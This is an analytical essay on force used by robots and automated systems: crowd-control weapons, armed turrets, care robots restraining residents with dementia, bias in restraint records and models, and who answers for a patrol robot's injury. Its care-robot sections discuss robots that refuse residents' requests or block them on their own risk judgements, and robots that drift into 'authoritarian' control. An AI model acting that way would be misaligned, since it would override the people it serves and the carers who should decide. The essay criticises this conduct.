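In *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (2017), Haar and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of rubber bullets, plastic bullets, bean bag rounds and similar projectiles. Of the 1,984 injured people in those studies, 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. These figures don't give the risk per shot, because people who were missed or only bruised rarely appear in medical studies. They probably also overstate the danger of sponge-tipped rounds, since projectiles containing metal caused 237 of the 300 disabilities.

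The harm depends heavily on which part of the body is hit. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 caused permanent blindness, while only 7 of 738 injuries to arms and legs caused permanent disability. This is the best evidence for the army's argument, because a turret that reliably hit legs could be much safer than a frightened soldier firing by hand. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper now at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that better aim and a lack of emotion could reduce violence.

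Projectiles can kill at close range and become inaccurate at long range, and several of the reviewed studies describe bystanders and peaceful demonstrators hit by rounds meant for others. A turret could help by measuring the distance and not firing when the person is too close, but better aim can't do much about a round that flies unpredictably after leaving the barrel.

Weapons that release several projectiles at once are worse still, and cause most of the eye injuries from this class of weapon, according to *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*. Single projectiles can also do serious harm. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* describes a 24-year-old man who needed intensive care for bleeding in and around the brain after reportedly being hit by a rubber bullet at the George Floyd protests.

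In the studies that recorded sex, 94% of the people injured by projectiles were men, and the average age was 23. Young men are therefore hurt most often, presumably because they are shot at most often. The studies can't show how many of them had been violent.

### Who is hurt by gas

The same team reviewed tear gas and pepper spray in *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (2017). Across 31 studies, 5,131 people were injured. Two of them died and 58 were permanently disabled. About 9% of the injuries were severe.

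Those averages may understate the harm gas does in a crowd. One American study of poison-centre cases involving hand-held pepper spray accounts for 3,671 of the injured people, none of whom was permanently disabled. Excluding it raises the share with permanent disabilities from about 1% to 4%. The 4% figure isn't a reliable estimate for crowds either, because some of the remaining studies included only people struck by gas canisters.

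Children, older people and people with chronic illnesses are most vulnerable to the chemicals. The gas may also reach them without anyone intending it, since wind carries it into homes and businesses. One study in the review covered 294 bystanders hurt by pepper grenades in India. One of the two people in the review who died was a man in Bahrain who stopped breathing after someone fired tear gas into his home. If the residents' account of Al-Aroub is right, closing the windows is a sensible precaution, but it leaves people whom no soldier chose to target responsible for avoiding injury.

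Panic can kill more people than the gas. Haar and colleagues left stampedes out of their totals, but they list four between 2001 and 2015 that together killed at least 89 people, in Egypt, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Zimbabwe and South Africa. Small children and people who can't move quickly are presumably in particular danger, and a more accurate launcher would not protect them if the exits were too narrow.

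### What the United Nations asks for

*Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), sets out standards for these weapons. It isn't a treaty, but it applies the general law on force to particular weapons. Officers should generally fire projectiles only at a violent individual, to stop an imminent threat of injury to someone. They should aim at the legs or lower abdomen, not at the head, face or neck. OHCHR also warns that firing from a height makes head injuries more likely, which is a serious concern for a turret on a guard tower.

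Under the guidance, police should disperse a crowd only as a last resort. They should first try to identify violent people and separate them from the rest, so that everyone else can carry on protesting. If that fails and police turn to weapons that affect a group, they should first give a warning and allow time to obey it. They should not use irritants where people have no way out.

A turret that lets a soldier target one attacker could help an army follow this guidance, but using it to fire gas across a camp without warning, as residents of Al-Aroub describe, would breach the guidance.

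Haar and colleagues would restrict projectiles further. They conclude that these weapons are unsuitable for crowd control, partly because they are inaccurate. Better aiming would weaken that reason but wouldn't address their concerns about misuse and close-range injuries. They accept a limited role for gas when harm is imminent and police can't prevent it by safer means.

### Checking a claim that a device hits only the violent

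Smart Shooter's slogan, quoted by Vice, is "One Shot—One Hit". An assessor should separate such claims about accuracy from the claim that the operator aims only at violent people. To check the second claim, the assessor should start with the written orders, which should state what conduct justifies a shot, which ammunition soldiers or police may use, and who can change these rules. If the orders allow gas, the second claim fails unless everyone the gas can reach is violent.

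The assessor can test target selection with the weapon unloaded. Sixty volunteers, many dressed alike, mill about in a yard while three throw foam balls, then slip back into the group. Others wave, shield their faces or pull a thrower away. The assessor records who is in the sights each time the operator presses the trigger, and repeats the scenes with people of different races, ages and sexes in each role. None of the volunteers should have appeared in the software's training data.

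Accuracy should be tested separately with live projectiles and dummies, from the real height and over the real range of distances, with some dummies moving across the line of fire. The assessor should record which part of the body each round strikes. A sales demonstration is too short for this, because a weapon that hits a bystander about every seventh shot could still fire twenty shots without hitting one. For gas, the operator can release harmless smoke on days with different winds and use sensors at nearby windows, schools and clinics to measure how far it travels.

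Once the device is in use, the assessor needs video from well before each shot, the number of rounds fired, and injury figures from hospitals and local medics as well as from the operator. Injured people may avoid the authorities, so the operator's count will probably be too low. Total injuries matter more than injuries per round. If a turret halves the injuries per round but soldiers fire three times as many rounds because firing is easy and safe for them, total injuries rise by half.

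The assessor should also compare gatherings where people behaved similarly. If the authorities use a turret against one group's protest after three stones are thrown, but send a line of officers with shields to another group's protest after thirty, they are treating the groups unequally, even if every round the turret fires hits a stone-thrower.

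## Deciding when a care robot may hold someone back

Police and guards use force mainly to protect other people or property. Carers who restrain someone usually do it for that person's own good, so the rule has to be different. A woman with dementia who walks towards the front door of her care home at two in the morning threatens nobody. Under the sample rule for the shopping-centre robot, which allows a block only during an attack, a robot could never stand in her way. But if nobody stopped her, she might end up on the road in her nightdress.

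### Capacity and proportionality

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it arises. In England and Wales, a person has it if she can understand and weigh the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, and communicate a choice. The law presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice doesn't prove that someone lacks it. The woman at the door might be able to choose her supper but not to weigh the danger of an icy road, and she may be more confused at night than during the day. A dementia diagnosis in the robot's database is therefore not enough to determine whether she may go out.

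A carer generally may not restrain someone who has mental capacity just to keep them safe. *Law and Guidance in relation to restraint*, a paper from the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, explains when a carer may restrain someone who lacks it. The carer must reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity for the decision and that the act is in the person's best interests. Under section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the carer must also reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. If a resident is hitting somebody else, the carer has to rely on the common law instead, according to Care England's *Care Planning Tool*.

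The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* defines restraint as using or threatening force to overcome resistance, or restricting someone's movement "whether or not P resists", where P is the person receiving care. The Act's official notes give the examples of pulling someone away from a road, fastening a seat belt and sedating a patient for treatment. A robot that blocks a doorway therefore restrains the person inside even if she goes back to bed without resisting.

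Only in extreme cases is it clear whether restraint is proportionate. A fair chance of death on a fast road may justify a locked door, but a small chance of a bruise in a fenced garden can't. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Dementia* (2009) found little guidance on the cases in between. It also recommended replacing risk assessments with "risk-benefit assessments", because someone who loses the use of her cooker may lose the pleasure of cooking. Robots are badly suited to weighing risks against benefits because a sensor that can detect a wet floor can't measure what an evening walk is worth to someone who has taken one all her life.

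Least-restrictive practice means looking for a gentler way to achieve the same purpose before restraining anyone. Kent County Council's *Guidance on restraint* has staff ask whether they have done everything possible to help the person decide for herself, and whether a less restrictive option exists.

All these tests depend on what a carer reasonably believes. A robot has only a score, which is unlikely to count as a belief under the Act. A manager who sets the robot to block the door after dark has a belief about residents in general, not about this woman tonight. Unless a carer looks at the situation and approves the block, a court may have no belief about her to examine.

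### When restraint becomes detention

Restraint that lasts long enough, or controls enough of someone's life, can become a deprivation of liberty, which needs separate legal authority. From 2014, British courts used a fairly simple test from the *Cheshire West* case. A person who lacked the capacity to agree to her living arrangements was deprived of her liberty if staff supervised and controlled her continuously and she was not free to leave, even if she seemed content.

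On 2 June 2026, seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) gives the main reasoning. Courts must now consider the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions together. Someone without legal capacity can still give valid consent if she has a basic understanding of her situation and shows that she accepts it. If there is serious doubt, nobody should infer consent.

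The ruling affects about 400,000 people in England and Wales, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that took part in the case called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation".

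Signs of acceptance now carry more legal weight, so a robot's records matter more. If a resident turns back whenever the robot speaks, its log will show repeated compliance, and the home could cite that as evidence that she accepts living there, even though she may be afraid of the robot. A carer who knows her should record how she reacted, because nobody can tell acceptance from fear using the log alone.

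### What care robots do now

Most care robots remind, monitor, entertain or accompany people. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes a typical design for a Swiss nursing home, in which the robot finds a resident, reminds her of a therapy appointment, guides her to the room and hands her over to the therapist. Models such as Pepper and NAO can't lift anyone out of bed, and NAO and Lio can't lead a person by the hand or support her as she walks (Kropf, 2025, *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*). Other machines do lift people or move them between bed and wheelchair. But robots for elderly care are still mostly being explored or tested in small pilots, according to *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

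No publicly documented care robot seems to decide by itself to hold or block a resident. But a robot could also restrain someone less visibly, by not helping her move. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics counts it as restraint to leave a person in a low seat that she can't get out of without help. Suppose a resident needs a lifting robot to leave her chair, and its software refuses her request because it rates her risk of falling as high. The robot has then kept her in the chair without touching her. An audit that looked only for holding and blocking would miss this, so an assessor should also ask for a log of refused requests.

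### The argument about "authoritarian robotics"

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, ask what a carer should do when an elderly person opens a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives. The answer depends on the person. Leaping on them would normally be wrong, but it might be a duty if they had severe suicidal tendencies. Even a spoken warning could be out of place for someone who has dementia but is well enough to live at home. If a young child opened the drawer, a carer would take the knives away.

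Sharkey and Sharkey warn of a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". A robot that only watches still needs a human supervisor, so they expect commercial pressure to favour robots that can act alone. If such a robot could stop someone from walking into heavy traffic, it would be hard to say that it shouldn't. It seems a short step from there to taking matches out of the person's hand, standing between them and a gas stove, or gently holding them. But each step relies on the robot to classify what is dangerous. It might take doughnuts from a child to prevent obesity, or a bottle from an older woman in case she gets drunk and falls. For an older person, they write, the result could be equivalent to imprisonment at home without trial, because the technology would bypass the legal procedures for restricting someone's liberty.

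There is a plausible reason to expect a slippery slope here. Adding a hazard to the software's list is easy, and a home that fears complaints after a fall has a motive to add it. Few people will complain that a resident was kept from taking a walk.

Sharkey and Sharkey also thought robots were poor at understanding social context and predicting intentions. That claim is weaker now that vision-language models are much better at interpreting a scene. But better vision doesn't solve the knife-drawer problem, because the right response depends on the person's history, capacity and wishes. Her care plan would give a robot some of this information. The robot would still have to judge whether she can weigh the risk tonight, which is hard even for people who know her well.

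### The reply from relational autonomy

Kropf, an ethicist at the University of Graz, questions the idea of freedom behind such fears. If autonomy means making rational choices alone, dementia steadily destroys it and any outside influence looks like a further loss. On a relational view of autonomy, people form and carry out their choices with others. Relatives who know what a woman with dementia has cared about can help identify her wishes, act on them and give reasons for what they decide. This help can preserve her autonomy even after she can no longer explain herself.

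Kropf applies the idea to someone at risk of falling out of a chair. People would call it neglect if a nurse failed to react, yet they see a loss of self-determination when a machine intervenes. Kropf finds it more plausible that both people and machines may intervene, and that intervening can even strengthen the person's autonomy.

That is a good answer to anyone who objects to an intervention only because a machine carries it out. Sharkey and Sharkey don't make that objection, since they find it hard to fault a robot that stops someone from walking into traffic. They worry about how the robot decides what is dangerous, and relational autonomy makes that decision harder. The robot would need to know, for example, that this woman worked night shifts for thirty years and calms down after a walk along the corridor.

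A care robot would also need to justify restraining someone. Kropf accepts that a robot's explanation comes from its code and not from weighing reasons, but thinks that even an apparent justification can be useful. An apparent justification isn't enough for restraint, because someone has to be able to listen to the resident's objection and change the decision. Kropf also limits the argument to early dementia, but the question of restraint probably comes up more often in the later stages.

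### What residents, relatives and staff want

Zhong and Schmiedel summarise an earlier international study in which older people and carers put autonomy above other values except where safety was at risk. Safety is at risk in nearly every case in which anyone would consider restraint, so the ranking does little to help decide when a robot may hold someone back.

Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed five residents, three relatives, eight care staff, five therapists and two bystanders about a robot that only reminds and guides people. For each of the robot's tasks, participants chose the three most important values from a set of 14 cards. They valued safety, trust, care, privacy and autonomy, which sometimes conflicted. Calmness also came up, though earlier research had tended to overlook it. Calmness matters for restraint because a loud warning could make a confused person more agitated and so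 seem to justify a stronger response. Because the robot in the study doesn't restrain anyone, the interviews are indirect evidence about what residents would think of one that blocked their way.

The clearest hope that robots would reduce restraint comes from An and colleagues' interviews with 31 nursing assistants at five care homes in Chengdu, China, in late 2025. One assistant wanted a robot to follow and chat with residents who try to stand up as soon as staff turn away. "If we keep restraining them all the time, we would feel bad," she said. Others wanted a robot to check sleeping residents without waking them, since staff had to go round the rooms every two hours.

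Some of the assistants' other hopes could lead to more restraint. Two complained that residents secretly lower their bed rails at night and may then fall. A robot that detected this could help a resident get safely to the toilet or help staff keep the rails up. The assistants also feared that a robot would misread people. One mentioned a man who says "sit down" when he wants to stand up. Another worried that a robot would hurt residents who were too slow to get out of its way.

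Only four of the 31 had used any robot, and none of those robots replaced restraint, so their hope remains untested. That hope also depends on staffing. One assistant expected managers to give him more residents to look after once robots arrived. If that happened, staff would take longer to answer the robot's alerts and might restrain people more. A home can check whether restraint rises or falls by recording the minutes of restraint per resident for some months before and after the robot arrives.

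Intensive-care nurses in Istanbul set firmer limits in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026), a study that used scenarios and group discussions with 38 nurses. They welcomed help with paperwork and physical work but found it unacceptable for a robot to act independently in direct contact with patients or with vulnerable people. They also wanted to be able to question, delay or override any recommendation. A robot that restrained residents on its own would violate all of these limits, although most of the nurses had rarely used AI in their work and were judging imagined systems.

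### Whom hospital staff restrain

Robots might treat people more equally than human carers do, because their consistent behaviour could avoid carers' biases about age, race or gender. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) found this argument in their review of 248 publications, *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*. But a robot that learns from records of human restraint could pick up the same biases and apply them consistently.

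Some of the best records of who gets restrained come from American hospitals. Johnson, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Disparate Application of Physical Restraints on Patients*, studied 6,631 mental-health visits to two San Francisco emergency departments. Staff restrained 19.3% of Black patients, 14.3% of white patients and 11.9% of Asian patients. The odds of restraint (the chance of being restrained divided by the chance of not being restrained) were 0.24 for Black patients and 0.14 for Asian patients, a ratio of about 1.8. Adjusting for factors such as age, insurance, housing and how the patient arrived reduced the ratio to 1.54.

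That figure compares Black patients with Asian patients, not white patients. White patients' adjusted odds were 1.20 times those of Asian patients, a difference that could be due to chance, so Black patients' odds were roughly 1.3 times those of white patients. The disparity for Black patients was clear at the university hospital and just short of statistical significance at the public one. Arriving by ambulance was a stronger predictor than race.

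*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Patient Restraint in Emergency Departments* (Chang-Sing, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in a much larger sample of 4.26 million visits to 13 hospitals. The study counted only restraint for violent behaviour, which staff ordered in about 0.5% of visits. Black patients had 1.33 times the adjusted odds of being restrained that white patients had, while Hispanic patients had slightly lower odds than white patients. *Association of Race/Ethnicity and Other Demographic Characteristics With Use of Physical Restraints* (Wong, Whitfill and colleagues, 2021) found a smaller ratio of 1.13 for Black patients at three Connecticut hospitals. The two studies probably share some patients, so they aren't fully independent.

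Chang-Sing and colleagues also estimated that arrival with police accounted for about 11% of the disparity. Black patients were more likely than others to arrive that way, and patients who did had 5.5 times the adjusted odds of restraint. The police may have frightened patients, or their presence may have made staff expect violence. The records can't prove that police transport caused any of the restraint, and even if it did, nearly nine-tenths of the disparity must have another explanation.

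The pattern is different in intensive care, where staff often restrain patients to stop them from pulling out tubes, not because they are violent. Lange, Celi and colleagues (2026) found in *Physical restraint use in a United States intensive care unit* that staff at a Boston hospital had restrained 41% of 51,838 patients. The adjusted odds of being restrained were 0.84 for Asian patients and 0.87 for Hispanic patients, compared with white patients. Patients whose main language was not English had 1.21 times the odds of English speakers, perhaps partly because staff couldn't explain things to them or reassure them as easily.

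Whether Black patients had higher odds of being restrained depended on how the researchers matched them with white patients. When each Black patient was matched with a white patient similar in age, sex, language, illness and psychiatric diagnosis, the odds were the same. When the researchers left out age, sex and language, the odds for Black patients were 1.14 times as high. When they also left out psychiatric diagnoses, the gap disappeared. Lange and colleagues suggest that diagnosis may be one of the steps through which race affects restraint. If doctors more readily diagnose psychosis in Black patients, adjusting for diagnosis would hide part of the disparity. The warning is sensible, but these figures don't clearly support it, because leaving out the diagnoses made the gap smaller.

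None of these studies covers care homes, and none shows which individual restraints were unjustified. Staff may have restrained some Black patients who posed no danger, or failed to restrain some white patients who posed a danger. A designer who trained a robot on such records would face the same uncertainty.

### How a model learns staff decisions instead of danger

A model learns to predict a label, the recorded answer for each past case. Label bias arises when that answer differs from what the designer wants to know, and differs more for some groups than others. A care home wants to know who is in danger, but its records mostly show whom staff restrained.

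In this invented example, a care home's records cover 1,000 incidents in each of two groups, with the same amount of real danger in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with real danger | 100 | 100 |
| Staff restrained the person (60%) | 60 | 60 |
| Harmless incidents | 900 | 900 |
| Staff restrained the person anyway | 18 (2%) | 54 (6%) |
| Total labelled "restrained" | 78 | 114 |

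Staff introduce the bias by restraining harmless people in group B three times as often. A model trained on the last row learns that restraint is 46% more common in group B, and the designer mistakes this for a higher risk, although both groups pose the same danger.

Testing the model against staff records can fail to reveal the mistake. If the model flagged exactly the incidents in which staff had used restraint, it would score 100%, even though 47% of the people it flagged in group B would be harmless, compared with 23% in group A. Equal error rates or calibration across the groups would not rule out the mistake if the tester calculated them from the same records.

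Once the robot is in use, the bias can reinforce itself, because the home records the robot's blocks as restraint and the next version of the model is trained on those records. Removing race from the data may not reduce the bias, since arrival with police or an earlier restraint can indirectly indicate a person's race.

Better labels are hard to obtain because once a carer has stopped someone at the door, nobody can find out whether she would have come to harm. The home could show several reviewers the video up to just before staff stepped in, without revealing what the staff did, and ask how much danger the person was in. Reviewers can be biased too, so the home should choose people from different backgrounds and check whether they disagree more about some groups than others.

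### Predicting violence from patients' notes

Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, studied about 3,200 admissions at each of two Dutch psychiatric centres. Their model used clinical notes written up to the end of a patient's first day to predict whether staff would report any violent or threatening behaviour during the rest of the first four weeks. Staff reported such behaviour in 9.1% of admissions at one centre and 7.7% at the other.

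The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with a reported incident higher than one without. Guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would produce 1. The AUC was 0.80 at the first centre and 0.76 at the second. When the researchers swapped the two trained models between the centres, the AUC fell to 0.72 and 0.64.

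Despite an AUC of 0.80, the model made many errors. At the first centre, staff reported no incident in 188 of the 285 admissions the model flagged, and it missed two-thirds of the admissions in which an incident did occur. At the second centre, the first centre's model found only 13% of the admissions with incidents. A care-robot vendor therefore can't rely on results from one home to show that its software works in another.

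The labels came from staff reports, which included verbal threats. Nurses may report a shout from one patient and ignore the same shout from another. Some of the words most closely linked to later incidents described earlier staff actions, such as "emergency medication" at one centre and "seclusion room" at the other. Those words may indicate real danger, since staff rarely seclude calm people, but predictions based on them would also repeat any bias in those decisions. The dataset didn't include ethnicity, so Menger and colleagues couldn't compare ethnic groups.

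Their methods are old, and a current language model would probably extract more information from the same notes, but it would have the same problem with the labels. Anyone buying a newer system should ask how it performs for each group at their own site and who decided what counted as violence.

### A resident at the door at night

A robot may not need to predict anything about the woman in the care home from her history. It can see that she has left her room, which way she is walking and where the door leads. Suppose she walks steadily at half a metre a second, the exit is 45 metres from her room, a busy road is 60 metres beyond the exit, and it is freezing outside. Staff have already assessed her as unable to weigh the danger of going out alone at night, and have written a plan with her and her daughter.

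The robot starts with the mildest response and moves on only if that fails.

| Response | Restraint under the Act? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the night carer that she has left her room | No | Robot |
| Turn on a low light, greet her and ask what she needs | No | Robot |
| Offer to go with her to the toilet, the kitchen or round the corridor | No | Robot |
| Tell her that it is dark and icy, and ask her to wait for the carer | No, unless it threatens to stop her | Robot |
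| Keep the exit shut for up to a minute | Yes | Carer watching live video |
| Take her arm | Yes | Carer, in person |

On most nights, the robot should not need to go past the first three steps, because people who get up often want something ordinary, such as the toilet, food or company. The robot should speak the person's first language, which some people with dementia understand better than one they learned later. It should never treat silence as a refusal.

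The table omits the robot's own body because the robot should not use it as a barrier. A frail person who bumps into a heavy machine could break a hip, and a closed door is less likely to knock her over. The door must still open when the fire alarm sounds.

The first step makes the biggest difference to whether anyone needs to restrain her. She takes 90 seconds to reach the exit and another two minutes to reach the road. If the carer is 90 seconds from the exit and the robot alerts them straight away, the two reach the exit together. If the robot waits until the woman opens the door, she is already 45 metres outside when the carer gets to the exit, and only 15 metres from the road. That is dangerously close, and an early alert avoids the danger without a lock.

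Now suppose the home has cut its night staff because it has a robot, and the nearest carer is four minutes away. Even with an early alert, the woman would reach the road half a minute before the carer reached the exit. Keeping the door shut would seem necessary, but only because the home had removed the less restrictive option. An assessor should compare staffing before and after the robot's arrival before accepting that any restraint was necessary.

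The hardest case is when no carer answers. If the robot had to treat silence as a no, it would let the woman walk out onto an icy road. One defensible exception is a short delay that staff have approved in advance for her specifically, after assessing her capacity and considering what she enjoys and fears. At least one person would then have formed a belief about her, though not about her situation tonight. The delay should apply only to that door, end after a minute and set off a louder call for help. It wouldn't be justified if the door led to a fenced garden.

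The same steps would be wrong for a resident who has mental capacity and wants to go outside for a cigarette. The robot could mention the ice, but it would have to let him out.

To check for unequal treatment, an assessor can run a matched-pair test of this walk, varying the actors' race, accent and language. The important results are how far down the table the robot goes before it stops and how quickly it gets there. The assessor should also change one detail in the care record, such as an old note about restraint, and see whether the robot becomes stricter with the same person.

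In the morning, a carer should review what happened and ask the woman about it, even if she doesn't remember. If she goes to the door every night, the repeated one-minute delays may together need legal authority. Her trips to the door may also mean that she would like a walk before bed.

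## Establishing who answers for an injury

After a police robot hurts someone, five companies or people may each be able to blame another. A care home, by contrast, can review a night when something went wrong because everyone knows who was on duty and who kept the door shut.

In an invented case, a city's police department runs a patrol robot armed with pepper spray in a station car park. A 58-year-old man is waiting there for a taxi, with a folded umbrella under his arm. The robot's detector gives the umbrella a score of 0.62 for being a long gun, just above the alarm threshold of 0.60. An operator at headquarters sees a still picture with a red box around the umbrella and the label "long gun". Four seconds later she approves force, and the robot sprays the man in the face. He has asthma and spends two nights in hospital.

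### What each party can plead

One company supplied the vision model inside the detector, another built the robot and a third installed it. The police department decided to use it, and the operator approved the spray.

| Party | Plea | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | It sold a general-purpose model and never offered it for decisions about force | Licence terms, sales emails, tests on guns and harmless look-alikes |
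| Robot maker | The robot left the factory with a threshold of 0.75 | Factory settings, manual, update history, false-alarm tests by group |
| Installer | The police wanted fewer misses, and the maker's menu allowed 0.60 | Who lowered the threshold, when and at whose request, and any tests afterwards |
| Police department | It trained its staff, and the operator broke the written policy | Training attendance, staffing, earlier false alarms and what managers did about them |
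| Operator | She had seconds, one picture and a label that called the umbrella a gun | A copy of her screen with times, and whether live video was available |

Every plea could be true. At the factory threshold the robot would have ignored the umbrella, and on live video the operator might have recognised it. But a plea is weaker if the party had reason to expect the mistake. The maker can hardly blame the installer for choosing 0.60 if the maker offered that setting in its own menu and had never measured false alarms there. The department's plea is also weak if its logs contain a dozen earlier alarms about umbrellas and walking sticks and nobody raised the threshold.

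The operator is the easiest to blame because her name is next to the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers, because they take the blame when a system they had little control over fails. But an operator can deserve blame, for example if she had no time limit and gave her approval without checking live video that was one click away.

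Claims that someone else is responsible for an injury can stem from the way engineers divide their work. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often thought that the questions in ethics guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they had no power to answer them. They built software from other people's modules and passed it on for others to build on. Someone who makes a module can therefore leave fairness to its users, while the users assume that its maker has dealt with it.

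The interviews can't show how common this attitude is among robot makers. But the car-park robot has the same kind of supply chain, in which the model supplier never saw the robot and the installer never saw the training images. A contract could help by naming who must test the complete robot across groups at the threshold in use, and who can switch off the spray if it fails.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

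A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their reasoning has five steps.

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough knowledge and control to prevent it.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns from experience or chooses its own targets.
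3. The people who made or used the machine are therefore not to blame for some of the harm it does.
4. The machine isn't to blame either, because nobody can meaningfully punish something that can't suffer.
5. For some harm, then, nobody is to blame.

The first step follows ordinary morality, since few people would blame a driver for a brake failure that no inspection could have found. In the second, Matthias means machines that keep learning after they are sold, so their behaviour depends on experience their makers never saw. Sparrow defends the third by considering who might be held responsible. The programmer may have warned buyers that the weapon could choose wrongly, and the commander doesn't decide whom it attacks once it selects its own targets. Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.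 He compares them to child soldiers, who also choose whom to shoot without being fully responsible.

For a patrol robot, the second step is the weakest. Errors that nobody can predict one by one may still happen at a predictable rate. The police could not have known that the robot would mistake a particular umbrella for a gun, but a month's trial with the spray disabled might have shown that it made such a mistake about once in a thousand encounters. Anyone who then enabled the spray would know that it would hurt harmless people unless the operators caught every error.

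One reply to the argument borrows from the law of war. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that their troops were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to stop them. A police chief who read monthly reports of false alarms and did not change the threshold would be in a similar position. Strictly, though, the doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, which a robot can't do. The doctrine also helps little with the first accident, before anyone has had a warning.

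Another option is strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault. Courts have long applied it to explosives and dangerous animals. The injured man would be compensated, and whoever paid would have a reason to prevent the next injury. But nobody would have to admit a wrong, and a rich company could treat the payments as a running cost. Strict liability can also be unfair between groups, because compensation partly reflects lost earnings. Spraying a retired or low-paid man may cost a company less than spraying a banker, so a company that responded only to cost would have less reason to fix errors that mainly harm poor people.

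In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher of technology Deborah Johnson argues that whether complex machines create a gap in responsibility depends on how people decide to design them and who they decide will answer for them. A driver who falls asleep can't control the car when it crashes, but could have stopped earlier. Similarly, a police department that can't predict what its robot will do could have chosen not to equip it with the spray.

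This last reply is the most convincing for existing robots, because in every documented civilian system a person has to act before the software's output can lead to physical force. It doesn't settle how to divide blame among several people who each made a small choice. To divide it, investigators first have to know who or what was controlling the machine.

### The robot that police seized in Cologne

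In October 2026, German police had to establish who should answer for harm involving a robot. According to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026), an Associated Press report, a humanoid robot about 120 centimetres tall sexually harassed a girl on a busy street in Cologne at night. Its suspected owner, aged 16, and a 19-year-old companion allegedly filmed the incident and streamed it online with commentary. Police found the robot in the boot of a car and seized it, along with both phones. They treated the two as suspects but had not charged them.

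Investigators were examining whether someone had programmed the movements in advance or controlled them live. If someone controlled the robot live, each movement was that person's act and the robot was a tool. If the robot was playing a stored routine, whoever started it chose the gestures and the place but perhaps did not choose the girl. The police did not mention a third possibility, that the robot's own software chose whom to approach. The suspects could then argue most plausibly that they never meant this to happen, though they would still have taken such a robot into a crowd.

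In some of the videos, a young man shouts at the robot and pulls it back after it makes sexual gestures, while people nearby laugh. It is unclear from the videos whether he was trying to stop it or the shouting was part of the show. CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* (2026) reported the following day that investigators were still trying to find out whether the two had controlled the robot deliberately. If the seized phones hold a record of commands, investigators could match their times to the robot's movements in the stream.

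The answer also determines where to look for unfair treatment. In the videos, the two escort the robot towards a group of women. If a person chose the women, testing the robot's software would not show why it approached them. It is also unclear whether a person was directing the humanoid that kicked a child in Urumqi.

### Why one injury can't prove discrimination

The man with the umbrella can prove that a robot sprayed him. If he is Black and suspects that it would have ignored a white man, he will find that much harder to prove, because he saw only one encounter. A disparity appears only across many encounters, including those in which the robot did nothing.

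Suppose the robot's alarm log for a year contains 60 false alarms, 40 about Black people and 20 about white people. If 40,000 harmless Black people and 20,000 harmless white people passed it, the false-alarm rate was 0.1% for both groups. If instead 20,000 harmless Black people and 40,000 harmless white people passed it, the rates were 0.2% and 0.05%, so a harmless Black person was four times as likely to set off an alarm. The alarm log is identical in both cases, so the man's lawyers also need a record of the people whom the robot scanned without raising an alarm.

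A British court faced this problem in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a challenge to live face recognition. The police had figures on the people their cameras had flagged, but their system deleted everyone else's data almost immediately. The Court of Appeal accepted that nobody could check the software for racial or gender bias without knowing who those other people were, but it also noted that the deletion protected privacy. The police lost on this point because public bodies in Britain have a duty to consider equality, and the force had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias. Under that duty, the claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased.

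Courts differ on how much a victim must show before getting records about other people. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants facing crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles alleged that prosecutors had chosen them because of race, and they asked for the government's records. The U.S. Supreme Court refused because they had not shown that people of other races in a similar position had not been prosecuted. The defendants therefore needed evidence about those people before they could see the government's records about them. That rule covers criminal defendants. Someone suing for damages usually has better access, unless the judge dismisses the case early.

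The EU's highest court was a little more helpful in *Meister* (2012), where a rejected job applicant wanted to know whom the employer had hired. The court held that she had no right to the information, but that the employer's refusal to give any could count as part of the evidence of discrimination. A robot owner's refusal to release scan counts should be treated the same way.

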